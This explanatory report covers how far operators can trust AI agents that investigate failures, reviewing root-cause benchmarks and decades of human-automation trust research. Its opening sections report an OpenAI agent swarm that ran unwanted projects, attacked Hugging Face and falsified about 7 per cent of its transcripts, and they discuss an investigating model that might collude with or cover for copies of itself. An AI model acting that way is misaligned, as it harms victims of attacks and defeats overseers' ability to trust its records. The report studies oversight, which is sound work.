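The fuller data showed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent that was handing out hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had believed it was a stage in some joint project. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that before the third visit they could not tell whether the agents' orders and vetoes had any real function or were a kind of play-acting. Once they could trace messages from writer to reader, they saw large research projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. The attack on Hugging Face had grown out of one of these projects. Greenblatt recalled that they reached a decent understanding of some of this only on the final day.

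A better analysis agent would not have solved this problem, because it could not have read the missing transcripts. Asking how complete the evidence was did help. The writer Robin Sloan argues that delegated reading makes such questions less likely, because an AI that reads documents to answer a set of questions will return answers to those questions, whereas a person who reads the same documents also comes away with new ones. The investigation partly supports him. However, a sweep for agents that had deleted messages also found a communication channel that the sweep designed to find such channels had missed. Unexpected findings can therefore get through if someone reads the results closely enough to recognise them.

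### An investigator that was also a participant

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and was also one of the models under investigation, so some copies of it were judging what other copies had done. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents' activity, and an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use accounted for nearly all the rest.

One danger was that the model would sympathise with the agents it was investigating, and the lenient account of the malicious code change suggests that this danger was real. A more serious danger was deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew to be unwanted, and Wijk and colleagues thought that reading about this cooperation might encourage a model to protect the agents involved. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Cotra said on the podcast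 that it would have been very hard to tell if the model had kept the most worrying material from them. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. GPT-5.6 Sol's first search for deception missed this, and the investigators discovered it only on the third visit.

Greenblatt wrote that there was no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time, but he does not expect that to remain true. The agents in this case were also easier to follow than he expects later ones to be, because they reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people. He thinks AI's ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what it is doing, even with AI's help. His forecast is based on one incident, but he spent those days trying to use one group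 of agents to understand another.

Most operators investigate failed servers rather than people who might mislead them, so errors in reading and judgement matter more to them than the possibility of deceit. Benchmarks measure some of those errors directly.

### Scores on failures with known causes

A root-cause benchmark gives an agent the records of a failure and compares the agent's diagnosis with the true cause. In OpenRCA, a widely used example, the agent searches tens of gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces, which record how a request passed from one program to another. The score depends only on the final answer. *DataTrace* (2026), which presents a similar test for errors in data, reports that even strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA's cases.

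Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) sets a similar task for Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across large groups of machines. It contains 59 incidents that people wrote from real events, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. In one, seven alerts report high error rates because a person took servers offline by mistake. The agent works from a frozen snapshot of the system and must name the smallest set of components responsible for the failure. According to ConfigDeck, a technology site, an agent must find every true cause to score on an incident, and it can't list everything because the marking also rewards precision.

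When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46 and Qwen3.7 Max with 42, according to TokenFeed, another technology site. Newer models may do better. An agent earns no marks for an incident if it misses a cause, so an average of 47 per cent means that Claude found all the causes in at least 47 per cent of incidents. It may have found them somewhat more often and lost marks for also naming components that were not at fault. The one-point gap between the top two models is less than a single incident out of 59, so it is almost no evidence that one is more reliable than the other.

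Longer investigations were not more accurate. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30 per cent. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and a model may take more steps because it is already failing to find the cause. Still, operators should not take a long list of completed checks as a sign that the conclusion is sound.

A system's score on one benchmark can also be a poor guide to its score on another. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) compared RCA-Agent, which was designed for the OpenRCA benchmark, with a general-purpose coding agent not specially prepared to find root causes. On a different benchmark, RCAEval, RCA-Agent scored 5.1 per cent and the general agent 38.0 per cent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) likewise finds that simple set-ups diagnose failures better than hand-crafted agents do. *How Far Can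 Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that OpsAgent, one of the few systems built for OpenRCA, trains on 60 per cent of the benchmark's cases. Its results may reflect familiarity with the services in the benchmark, which an operator's own service will not resemble.

These scores would be easier to interpret alongside human scores. A result of 47 per cent is alarming if experienced engineers would score 95 on the same snapshots, but respectable if they would score 55. Snapshots also prevent engineers from doing things they could do in a real outage, such as asking a colleague what changed that morning or restarting one component to see what happens. An agent with access to the live system could do some of this too, so a benchmark score may understate what both can do.

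### Right answers without the evidence

A correct diagnosis can rest on a guess. OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, therefore also records the path by which each fault spread from one component to the next. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) gives its main result: 76.0 per cent of agents identified a correct service as the source of the failure, but only 61.5 per cent followed a path that the benchmark's makers had verified. If every agent that followed a verified path also named a correct service, then about one in five of the correct answers lacked a sound explanation. (The 76 per cent is much higher than the scores on the original OpenRCA, but naming a service is easier than naming exactly what went wrong inside it.)

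Agents that repair software can also reach a correct result through a poor process. *DataTrace* cites a study, AgentLens, in which between 0.5 and 23.2 per cent of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process. The models ranked differently by how many of their repairs passed the tests than by the quality of their process. In diagnosis, too, some agents in *Cloud-OpsBench*, including GPT-5, named both the faulty component and the cause correctly but scored zero for evidence.

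A lucky diagnosis leads to the same repair as a careful one, so an operator who only wants the service running again may not care how the agent reached it. But a lucky diagnosis inflates the agent's track record, because it counts as a success without being evidence that the agent will get the next one right. It is also less useful to an operator who wants to prevent a repeat, since that usually requires knowing how the fault spread. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) therefore calls for tests that examine how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer.

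### How a diagnosis goes wrong

The most familiar mistake is to blame something that changed at the same time as the failure but didn't cause it. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* describes an OpenRCA case in which a service slowed down at about 02:15. RCA-Agent found the right period but blamed network errors, because their count had jumped more than any other measurement. That count was always erratic when the system was busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another component, whose reading had risen modestly from almost nothing.

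Suppose, using invented figures, that the error counter usually stands at 1,000, give or take 800, and rises to 2,000, while processor use usually stands at 2 per cent, give or take 1, and rises to 30. The counter has gone up by 1,000 and processor use by only 28 percentage points, but the counter's rise is 1.25 times its normal variation and the processor's is 28 times. An engineer who knew the system would ignore the counter without calculating this. The agent lacked that context and could not get it from the size of the jump. Claude's repeated misreading of the broken cache was a similar mistake.

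Agents also settle on an explanation too early, or keep looking in the wrong place. *Cloud-OpsBench* describes agents that confirmed that the connections between services were normal but did not examine how traffic entered the system. Others found the right evidence but gave it too little weight, or confused faults with similar symptoms. For instance, a program may fail to download because its name is wrong or because the address of the server that stores it does not resolve. These examples come from selected cases, so they do not show how common each mistake is, but in many of them the investigation had gone wrong well before the agent wrote its conclusion.

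Some designs make an early mistake hard to correct. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes GALA, a system that uses statistics to list possible causes before language models examine them. The models mostly reorder and explain the list, so they have little chance of finding the true cause if it is not there. The operator may then receive a well-argued explanation that blames the wrong component.

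More capable models do not reliably avoid these habits. The same paper cites a study that ran five models on the whole OpenRCA benchmark and sorted their failures into twelve types. The most common types appeared in both weaker and stronger models, and rewriting the instructions did not remove them. In METR and Redwood's experience, better instructions helped somewhat, though the tasks were very different.

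Overconfidence makes all of these mistakes harder to catch, and the benchmarks barely measure it. ITBench-AA gives an agent that admits it cannot find the cause the same score as one that confidently blames the wrong component. If two agents each diagnosed 47 of 100 failures correctly, they would get the same score even if the first marked 40 of its 53 wrong answers as doubtful and the second presented every answer with equal confidence. But an operator who acted on every answer not marked doubtful would make 13 wrong repairs with the first agent and 53 with the second.

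## How does an operator's trust change when a system fails?

After finding a mistake in an AI's investigation, an operator has to decide how far to trust its next finding. Researchers began to measure this kind of decision in the late 1980s, using simulated factories where they could make a machine fail on purpose and observe what its operators did.

### Faults in a simulated factory

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray asked participants to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control a pump automatically or by hand, and the researchers made the pump malfunction. In *Trust in Automation, Part II* (1996), they report that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to that component's other functions, but not to independent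 components. Participants watched the automation more closely when they trusted it less.

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Moray used a similar plant with three automatic controllers. They introduced a fault that came and went, and later one that persisted over many runs. Participants rated their trust after each run. Trust fell gradually when a fault occurred, and took time to recover after the fault had gone.

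Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, which predicts each rating partly from the one before it. Its form is

*T*(*t*) = *φT*(*t* − 1) + *a*₁*P*(*t*) + *a*₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *b*₁*F*(*t*) + *b*₂*F*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*),

where *T*(*t*) is trust after run *t*, *P* is the plant's performance, *F* is the size of the fault and *e* is random variation. The researchers estimate the other terms from the ratings. The most important is *φ*, the share of past trust that carries over to the next run.

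A simplified example with invented numbers shows what *φ* does. Suppose trust is steady at 8 out of 10, *φ* is 0.6, and each run with a fault takes 2 points off. After a single fault, trust drops to 6, then climbs to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 over the next three runs, although the machine is working perfectly again. If the fault persists, trust drops to 6, 4.8 and 4.1, and eventually settles at 3. An operator's trust after one failure is therefore a poor predictor of their trust after ten.

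### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who loses trust in a machine may still keep using it. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray asked participants how much they trusted the automatic control and how confident they were in their own ability to control the plant. Participants generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards automatic or manual control explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the three controllers.

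The same failure can therefore have opposite effects on two operators. If it lowers trust from 8 to 6, an operator whose self-confidence is 7 will take over, while one whose self-confidence is 5 will leave the machine in charge. An operator with 17,000 log entries to read by Monday has little confidence in doing it by hand, so trust in the AI could fall a long way before the operator stopped using it.

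In these simulations, participants soon saw the effects of a fault and could take control at any moment. Investigators who rely on an AI often have neither advantage. But the comparison with self-confidence also held in an experiment with a modern AI assistant, described below.

### Do people punish machines more than people?

Muir, Lee and Moray studied how people react to faulty machines, but did not compare these reactions with reactions to people who make similar mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made that comparison in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five studies, about 360 people forecast how well students would do in a business degree from application details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some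 made forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

More than six in ten participants who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. The model's forecasts were more accurate throughout. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's for the business students, and 90 to 97 per cent more in two studies about airline passengers. Even participants who had seen the model forecast more accurately than they did were less likely to choose it.

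Dietvorst and colleagues used the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the human alternative. They found that people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster after similar mistakes. In one of the studies, some participants chose between the model and another person, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. The aversion therefore does not seem to be just a preference for one's own work, like that of Dzindolet and colleagues' participants, who turned down a better program's answers.

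Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looked like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same number as advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

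weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Participants gave advice from the algorithm an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for advice from people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guesses 150 pounds and then hears 170 settles on 159. The preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. It was also absent in a group of national security professionals, who gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

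### What explains the difference

Logg and colleagues' participants never learned whether the algorithm had been wrong. The same was true of the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study who had not seen the model's results, and most of them also chose the model. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Many people start out willing to follow an algorithm and become less willing once they have seen it err.

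Later experiments support this. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than a person's. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) also found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but they relied less on the algorithm once they were familiar with both advisers and had seen them err. This gap closed when the algorithm visibly improved with experience.

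Trust also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo et al., 2019) showed that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with those that seem objective, such as analysing financial data. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies, found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a person at the task and saw no need for the task to be tailored to the individual. Finding the cause of a server failure probably meets both conditions, so operators may start with a favourable opinion of AI investigators.

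A high opinion of a system can make its first visible error more damaging to trust. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues reported that people claimed to favour automated aids over human ones, yet were more likely to neglect good advice from the automated aid. They suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. People don't generally expect a colleague to be nearly perfect. If that explanation is right, operators who already know that language models make mistakes should react less sharply to another one. But when a vendor advertises an almost faultless agent, its customers should lose a lot of trust when the agent fails.

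### Changing a belief and changing behaviour

Most of these experiments measured trust and reliance a few times, but Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked people's beliefs after every success and failure. They gave 240 American adults three tasks and a simulated AI assistant, which they scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60 per cent when planning a day's travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

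Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. This seems hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, in which people lose trust in an algorithm after a few errors. However, the experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have been even slower to revise their opinion of a person.

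Opinions also carried over from one job to the next. A participant who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one job rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because the AI's accuracy at one job did not predict its accuracy at another. Outside the laboratory, some carry-over may be sensible, since a model good at one kind of reasoning is often good at others. The carry-over also matches Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads within a component. An assistant with one name and one chat window looks like a single component, so an operator who sees it misread a graph may also start to doubt its searches, even if they are excellent.

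The results also support Lee and Moray's account of self-confidence. A 10-point rise in a participant's belief in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21 per cent, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14 per cent, each with the other held constant.

An average can hide large differences in how people respond. Suppose ten operators see an error that should lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy by 10 points, and their average estimate falls by 5. All ten may have lowered their estimates by 5 points, or five may have lowered theirs by 10 and the other five not at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data from the same 240 people and found something closer to the second pattern. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3 per cent of rounds. When they did change it, they moved it about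 95 per cent as far as Bayes' rule implied.

Participants were more likely to change their estimate after a larger surprise. They were also somewhat more likely to change it after the AI was wrong than after it was right, even when the result was equally surprising, which would fit a greater sensitivity to failure. Those who never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds ended each job about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else. The two groups had started out almost equally wrong.

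Participants may have changed their minds even when their slider rating stayed the same. They may have rounded their answers, got tired of the question or thought a small change not worth reporting. The 95 per cent figure also excludes, by design, every case in which people ignored the evidence, so it does not show that most people learn well.

Still, the reanalysis separates two problems that a company would need to treat differently. After seeing an agent fail, an operator may not revise her opinion of it, or she may trust it less but keep approving every finding it sends her. Showing her more of its errors might help with the first problem but would do nothing for the second. Biswas and colleagues name both problems but do not test the second, because they did not model beliefs and later choices together.

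### Blame for errors and credit for corrections

An AI can also catch a human's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 157 people a simulated session in which a human adviser helped them choose university courses. In half of the versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from an AI. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

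Participants who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again, even though the mistake did no harm. In Muir and Moray's factory, too, a sign of incompetence was enough to lower trust. Catching the mistake did not measurably increase trust in the AI, but the study was too small to rule out a modest gain, and each participant saw only one session.

The AI never erred in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have punished the AI more than the adviser. It does show that people can be harsh about a harmless human error. It also suggests that trust in an AI could fall below what its record deserves if people notice its failures but give it little credit for the failures it prevents.

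### The outages of November 2026

Participants in an experiment know which adviser made the mistake, but when a large public system fails, people often form an opinion before anyone knows the cause. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and other office services failed around the world. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures across the country. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures within the following four days. Meanwhile, social media posts were warning of a global cyberattack on 17 November, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), and users began to connect the events.

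Many people suspected AI. *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026) reports that the FAA had adopted new AI tools only days before flights stopped, though their supplier denied any link. Nobody seems to have measured how common the suspicion was. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a survey of 1,050 likely voters, 46 per cent thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack and 28 per cent thought they were a coincidence, but a cyberattack need not involve AI.

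Microsoft and the FAA both said they had found no evidence of an AI cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a software defect that had been in its gateway servers since July. The defect did no noticeable harm until traffic increased while about 14 per cent of the servers' capacity was already out of action. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded those too, until more than 80 per cent had failed. The FAA traced its problem to a flood of connection attempts on old telecommunications equipment, and suspected a site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router.

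On 14 November, when investigators were still looking for the faulty equipment, the FAA's administrator said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". A statement that early shows only that nobody had found such evidence yet. Bri Frost, of the security firm Cloud Range, told Sunnucks that companies and officials lose trust by announcing conclusions before an investigation ends, even if they turn out to be right. Later reports gave stronger evidence that AI was not involved, because they identified a specific alternative cause. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays an account in The Guardian from 22 November, attributes the aviation failure to a single faulty router. Its date and number of cancelled flights differ from the FAA's, but it gives the same kind of cause.

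AI played an indirect part in some of the other failures. AI models now find security flaws in software much faster than people did, so companies hurry to install patches, the updates that repair these flaws, before attackers can exploit them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed patches. Bank of America had already hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. JPMorgan called its problem a software bug, which neither confirms nor rules out a faulty patch.

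Commentators drew opposite lessons from this. Tangermann (2026) blamed AI in the headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but the article describes organisations overloading their systems with updates. The Cato Institute, a think tank that argues against heavy regulation, replied that AI may have prevented something worse by finding the flaws first. Both can cite the same patches, because "AI caused the outage" can mean that an AI broke something or that people broke something while acting on what an AI told them.

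An operator needs to distinguish finding a flaw from knowing what its repair will affect. If the flaws were real, the outages are a reason to doubt that anyone, human or AI, had worked out what else each patch would affect, but not to doubt an AI's ability to find flaws. Amit Shah, the head of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI may find a flaw in seconds without knowing what the repair will break, while the person who approves the patch sees only the recommendation. An AI-led investigation could likewise produce a correct diagnosis that leads to a harmful repair. The operator would then be wrong to trust the diagnosis less, but also wrong to conclude that the AI had nothing to do with the harm.

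### When a harsher response is reasonable

There is a good argument for reacting more strongly to a machine's error than to the same error by a person, even though algorithm aversion cost participants money in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. If an engineer misreads a time zone in a log and blames the wrong server, her colleagues learn something about her but very little about engineers at other companies. If an AI makes the same mistake, every copy of that model with the same instructions may repeat it whenever it reads a similar log, so one visible error could mean that hundreds of others have gone unnoticed.

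Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which participants who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. This effect was stronger than the increase in distrust of people among participants who saw a person behave the same way. Extending distrust from one AI to others is reasonable only to the extent that the systems are similar. Two copies of one model share nearly everything, while a language model has very little in common with the statistical program in a weather forecast.

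The argument also applies only to errors that would recur under the same conditions. Language-model agents can examine the same records differently each time, so an operator can check for recurrence by running the agent on them ten times. An error that appears in only one run, such as misreading the time zone, was mostly chance, and there is little reason to treat it more harshly than a person's slip. If the same error appears in nine runs, the other copies probably have the same fault. Claude's repeated misreading of the broken cache looks like this kind of fault.

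A shared fault doesn't always make the AI a worse choice. If 100 companies each investigate one failure a day, using engineers who are independently wrong 5 per cent of the time, about five investigations a day will be wrong. If the companies all use the same AI instead, and it is right everywhere on 97 days out of 100 and wrong everywhere on the other three, an average of three investigations a day will be wrong. The AI is better if every wrong investigation does the same harm. But 100 wrong repairs on one day may overwhelm the specialists who could correct them. If that makes each one more than five-thirds as harmful as an isolated one, the engineers are better, even though they make more mistakes.

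Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several copies or safeguards at once. It is a reason for a regulator, or a company with thousands of agents, to be stricter with AI than with staff. It is a much weaker reason for someone choosing between two forecasters for a single job, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were. They needed to know only which would be more accurate on average, and the number of copies of the model did not affect their bonus.

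Human errors are not fully independent either. Engineers who learned from the same manual can all make the same mistake, and a misleading dashboard can fool a whole team. But copies of an AI resemble each other more closely than engineers do, which also makes them easier to correct. A better instruction can reach every copy in an afternoon, while a company would have to retrain its engineers one by one. A sharp loss of trust after a shared fault can therefore be reasonable, but it lasts too long if it continues after the operator has confirmed that the fault is gone. However, a repair may cover only one form of the fault, as Palcuie expected of a note telling Claude how to read the cache.

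## Why do people keep relying on systems they know can fail?

People can lose trust in a machine and still follow its instructions. In experiments, people have followed a computer after researchers warned them about its mistakes, and have followed a robot that had just led them to the wrong room. Organisations have relied on faulty systems for far longer, sometimes while technical staff were recording the faults. Limits on attention and effort explain much of why individuals do this. An organisation's reliance also depends on who bears the consequences when the system is wrong.

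### An aid that everyone knew was imperfect

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator for *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

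Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of them, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Missing a problem because an aid does not report it is called an error of omission. Participants also made errors of commission, following about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions even though the gauges or map contradicted them.

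Participants followed the aid when it was wrong even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. It announced 94 per cent of events, but on average they put the figure at 81 per cent, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, participants with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, but lost about six through its omissions and wrong instructions. Relying on the aid was therefore better than ignoring it, but they could have avoided most of the losses by looking at the gauges.

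Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

A second person may not catch these errors. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, although the second member also had arithmetic to do. Adding "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either.

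### The robot in the smoke

Participants in Skitka's experiments had several tasks but were in no apparent danger. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" first led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards a back exit, and all 26 followed its directions instead of leaving by the marked doorway they had come in by.

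In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, bad performance meant that the robot, steered by a hidden researcher, went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. In further trials, it stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but people still followed it in the emergency. Some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

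These volunteers, mostly students, may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. A robot that cannot find a meeting room might also still know where the fire exits are. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* in The Christian Science Monitor reports Robinette and colleagues' concern that people seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it fail. Lee and See describe purpose as one of three bases of trust, and here it seems to have outweighed performance.

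In earlier computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure, people saw the robot as an authority figure. If so, operators who stop trusting a system in calm conditions may trust it again in a crisis, when they most need to be wary of it. An outage also puts engineers under time pressure, though they can usually see more of the evidence than someone in a smoky corridor.

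### Attention, rare failures and effort

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on such errors in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In this research, complacency means monitoring automation too little to notice its failures. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it overlaps with automation bias because both depend on where people direct their attention.

People with other work to do watch a machine less closely when it seems reliable. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that detected engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Participants who had only the engine to watch caught nearly all of them, so people could detect the faults when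 they had no competing tasks.

Even people who look at the right evidence may not take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey describe participants who checked a display that contradicted the automation but followed the automation anyway. A record that an engineer opened a log before approving an AI's diagnosis therefore doesn't prove that the engineer considered what was in it.

Rare failures make checking seem pointless. If an AI is wrong once in 100 findings, an engineer who checks every finding will usually discover nothing wrong for weeks. Let *p* be the chance that a finding is wrong, *h* the time lost if the engineer accepts a wrong one, and *c* the time a check takes. If checks catch every error, then checking saves time on average only when

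*ph* > *c*.

With *p* at 1 per cent and a ten-minute check, a wrong finding must waste more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, before checking is worthwhile. Below that level, it is sensible for an engineer to skip the check. But the engineer may never recalculate when the AI starts a different kind of work, where it is wrong more often or its errors do more harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections.

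### Losing the skill to take over

Operators who monitor a machine for long enough may lose the ability to do its job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much of the work as possible. People are then left with whatever the designers could not automate, which usually includes dealing with abnormal conditions.

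This work needs skills that the automation no longer lets operators practise. An experienced operator of a chemical process can move it smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a computer make these adjustments, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall it more easily when they use it often, and they develop it by seeing the results of their decisions. When the automation fails, something is probably wrong with the process as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

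Operators also need to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer doesn't get that time. An engineer who takes over a failed investigation from an AI at three in the morning is in a similar position, although a good record of what the AI tried would help.

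The loss of skill can stay hidden for years because the first people to supervise a new system usually used to do the work themselves. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. A company could therefore find that its current engineers supervise an AI well and still learn little about how their successors will do.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can pay close attention to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers also ask people to judge whether a computer's decisions are right, even though they installed the computer because it makes those decisions faster or better than a person.

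In one experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice they thought came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions attributed to a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so even they misjudged most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the AI, and a real one's errors might be easier or harder to spot.

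### Checking a language model's answers

Unlike a gauge or a suggested rating, a language model can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn to recognise a model that misleads them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, some models always argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. In the fifth, a model could argue for either answer, and the researchers measured whether it persuaded the participant.

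Participants who had four conversations with a model that was wrong every time became more wary of it in the fifth only if they had been told the correct answer after each one. With that feedback, models that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and models that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without it, the figures were 38 per cent for models that had been right and 48 per cent for models that had been wrong, with no reliable difference between them.

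The questions were hard and often counterintuitive, and students in a preliminary test answered only 47 per cent of them correctly. Participants therefore had little knowledge they could use to spot the model's errors. An engineer reading an AI's account of an outage is usually better able to check it, because they can examine the logs and test the repair.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers. Participants followed the models' advice 83 per cent of the time and the human advisers' advice 65 per cent of the time. Trust in the models usually started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. This fits the earlier finding that many people are willing to follow an algorithm until they see it fail.

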